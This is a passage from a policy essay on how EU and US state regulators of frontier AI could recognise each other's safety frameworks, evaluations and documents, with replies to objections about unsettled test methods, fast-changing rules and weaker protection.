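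Jurisdictional certification would help with the problem Verdier identified, because neither California nor the EU would have to judge the other's supervision alone. It would also give governments a stronger reason to take part than a promise of less paperwork. But no organisation exists to do the certifying, and the threat of trade restrictions would make certification highly political. The EU and the US states could try a smaller version without trade restrictions, in which officials from each side review how the other handled a sample of filings. Tax authorities already review each other's information exchange in a similar way.

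Governments could instead agree on how to test models before deciding whether to accept each other's documents. The national institutes' joint exercises are a start. In 2023 NIST and Singapore also published a "crosswalk" matching their voluntary guidance on AI risk, so companies could see which steps satisfied both. A crosswalk between the Code and SB 53 would take little work and require no new law. The Code also lets the AI Office endorse risk information from the international network of AI institutes, and signatories must then take that information into account.

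Shared testing standards would help even if the EU and the states never recognised each other's rules. If both sides agreed on how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, developers could run the test once, and regulators could compare results across companies.

### Objections

Many people doubt that regulators can recognise each other's AI evaluations while the methods are still unsettled. Two competent teams can test the same model and reach different conclusions because one gives it better tools or spends longer trying to get around its safeguards. The Code addresses this problem by requiring signatories to test a model at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it. A regulator that accepts a foreign evaluator's conclusion without seeing how the tests were run cannot tell whether they met this standard.

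But companies usually describe the same tests in their European and American documents. If regulators let a company write up those tests only once, they lose no evidence as long as they still receive the methods, results and samples. The objection is much stronger when one evaluator's verdict would replace a second evaluation, because a second team might find a dangerous ability that the first missed. Regulators should therefore be slower to recognise evaluators than documents.

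Another objection is that the rules change too fast. New York replaced the text of its RAISE Act within months of the governor signing it, and the EU will probably revise the Code as well. A broad finding that two regimes are equivalent could be out of date within a year.

Recognising duties one at a time reduces this problem. If California changed its incident deadlines, the AI Office could reconsider its recognition of that duty and continue to accept frameworks. Some duties are also more stable than others. All nine regimes that CSIS compared include a published safety framework, while negotiators repeatedly added and removed requirements for outside evaluation. A regulator could begin by recognising frameworks and wait for the rules on outside evaluation to settle.

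The most serious objection is that recognising a weaker regime would lower protection. If the AI Office accepted Californian documents without conditions, developers could stop assessing manipulation and would no longer have to justify the risks they accept. Even the requirements the two sides share may not be enough, since CSIS describes them as the minimum everyone could agree on. It cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

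Conditions can prevent most of the direct loss. The AI Office could require a supplement covering everything missing from the Californian documents, and the states could accept European documents while keeping their stricter rules on publication and speed. The conditions could still weaken later, because companies will call each supplement a trade barrier and governments may bargain it away. The AI Office could make weakening them harder by publishing the reason for each condition and dropping a condition only when the state adopts the missing duty.
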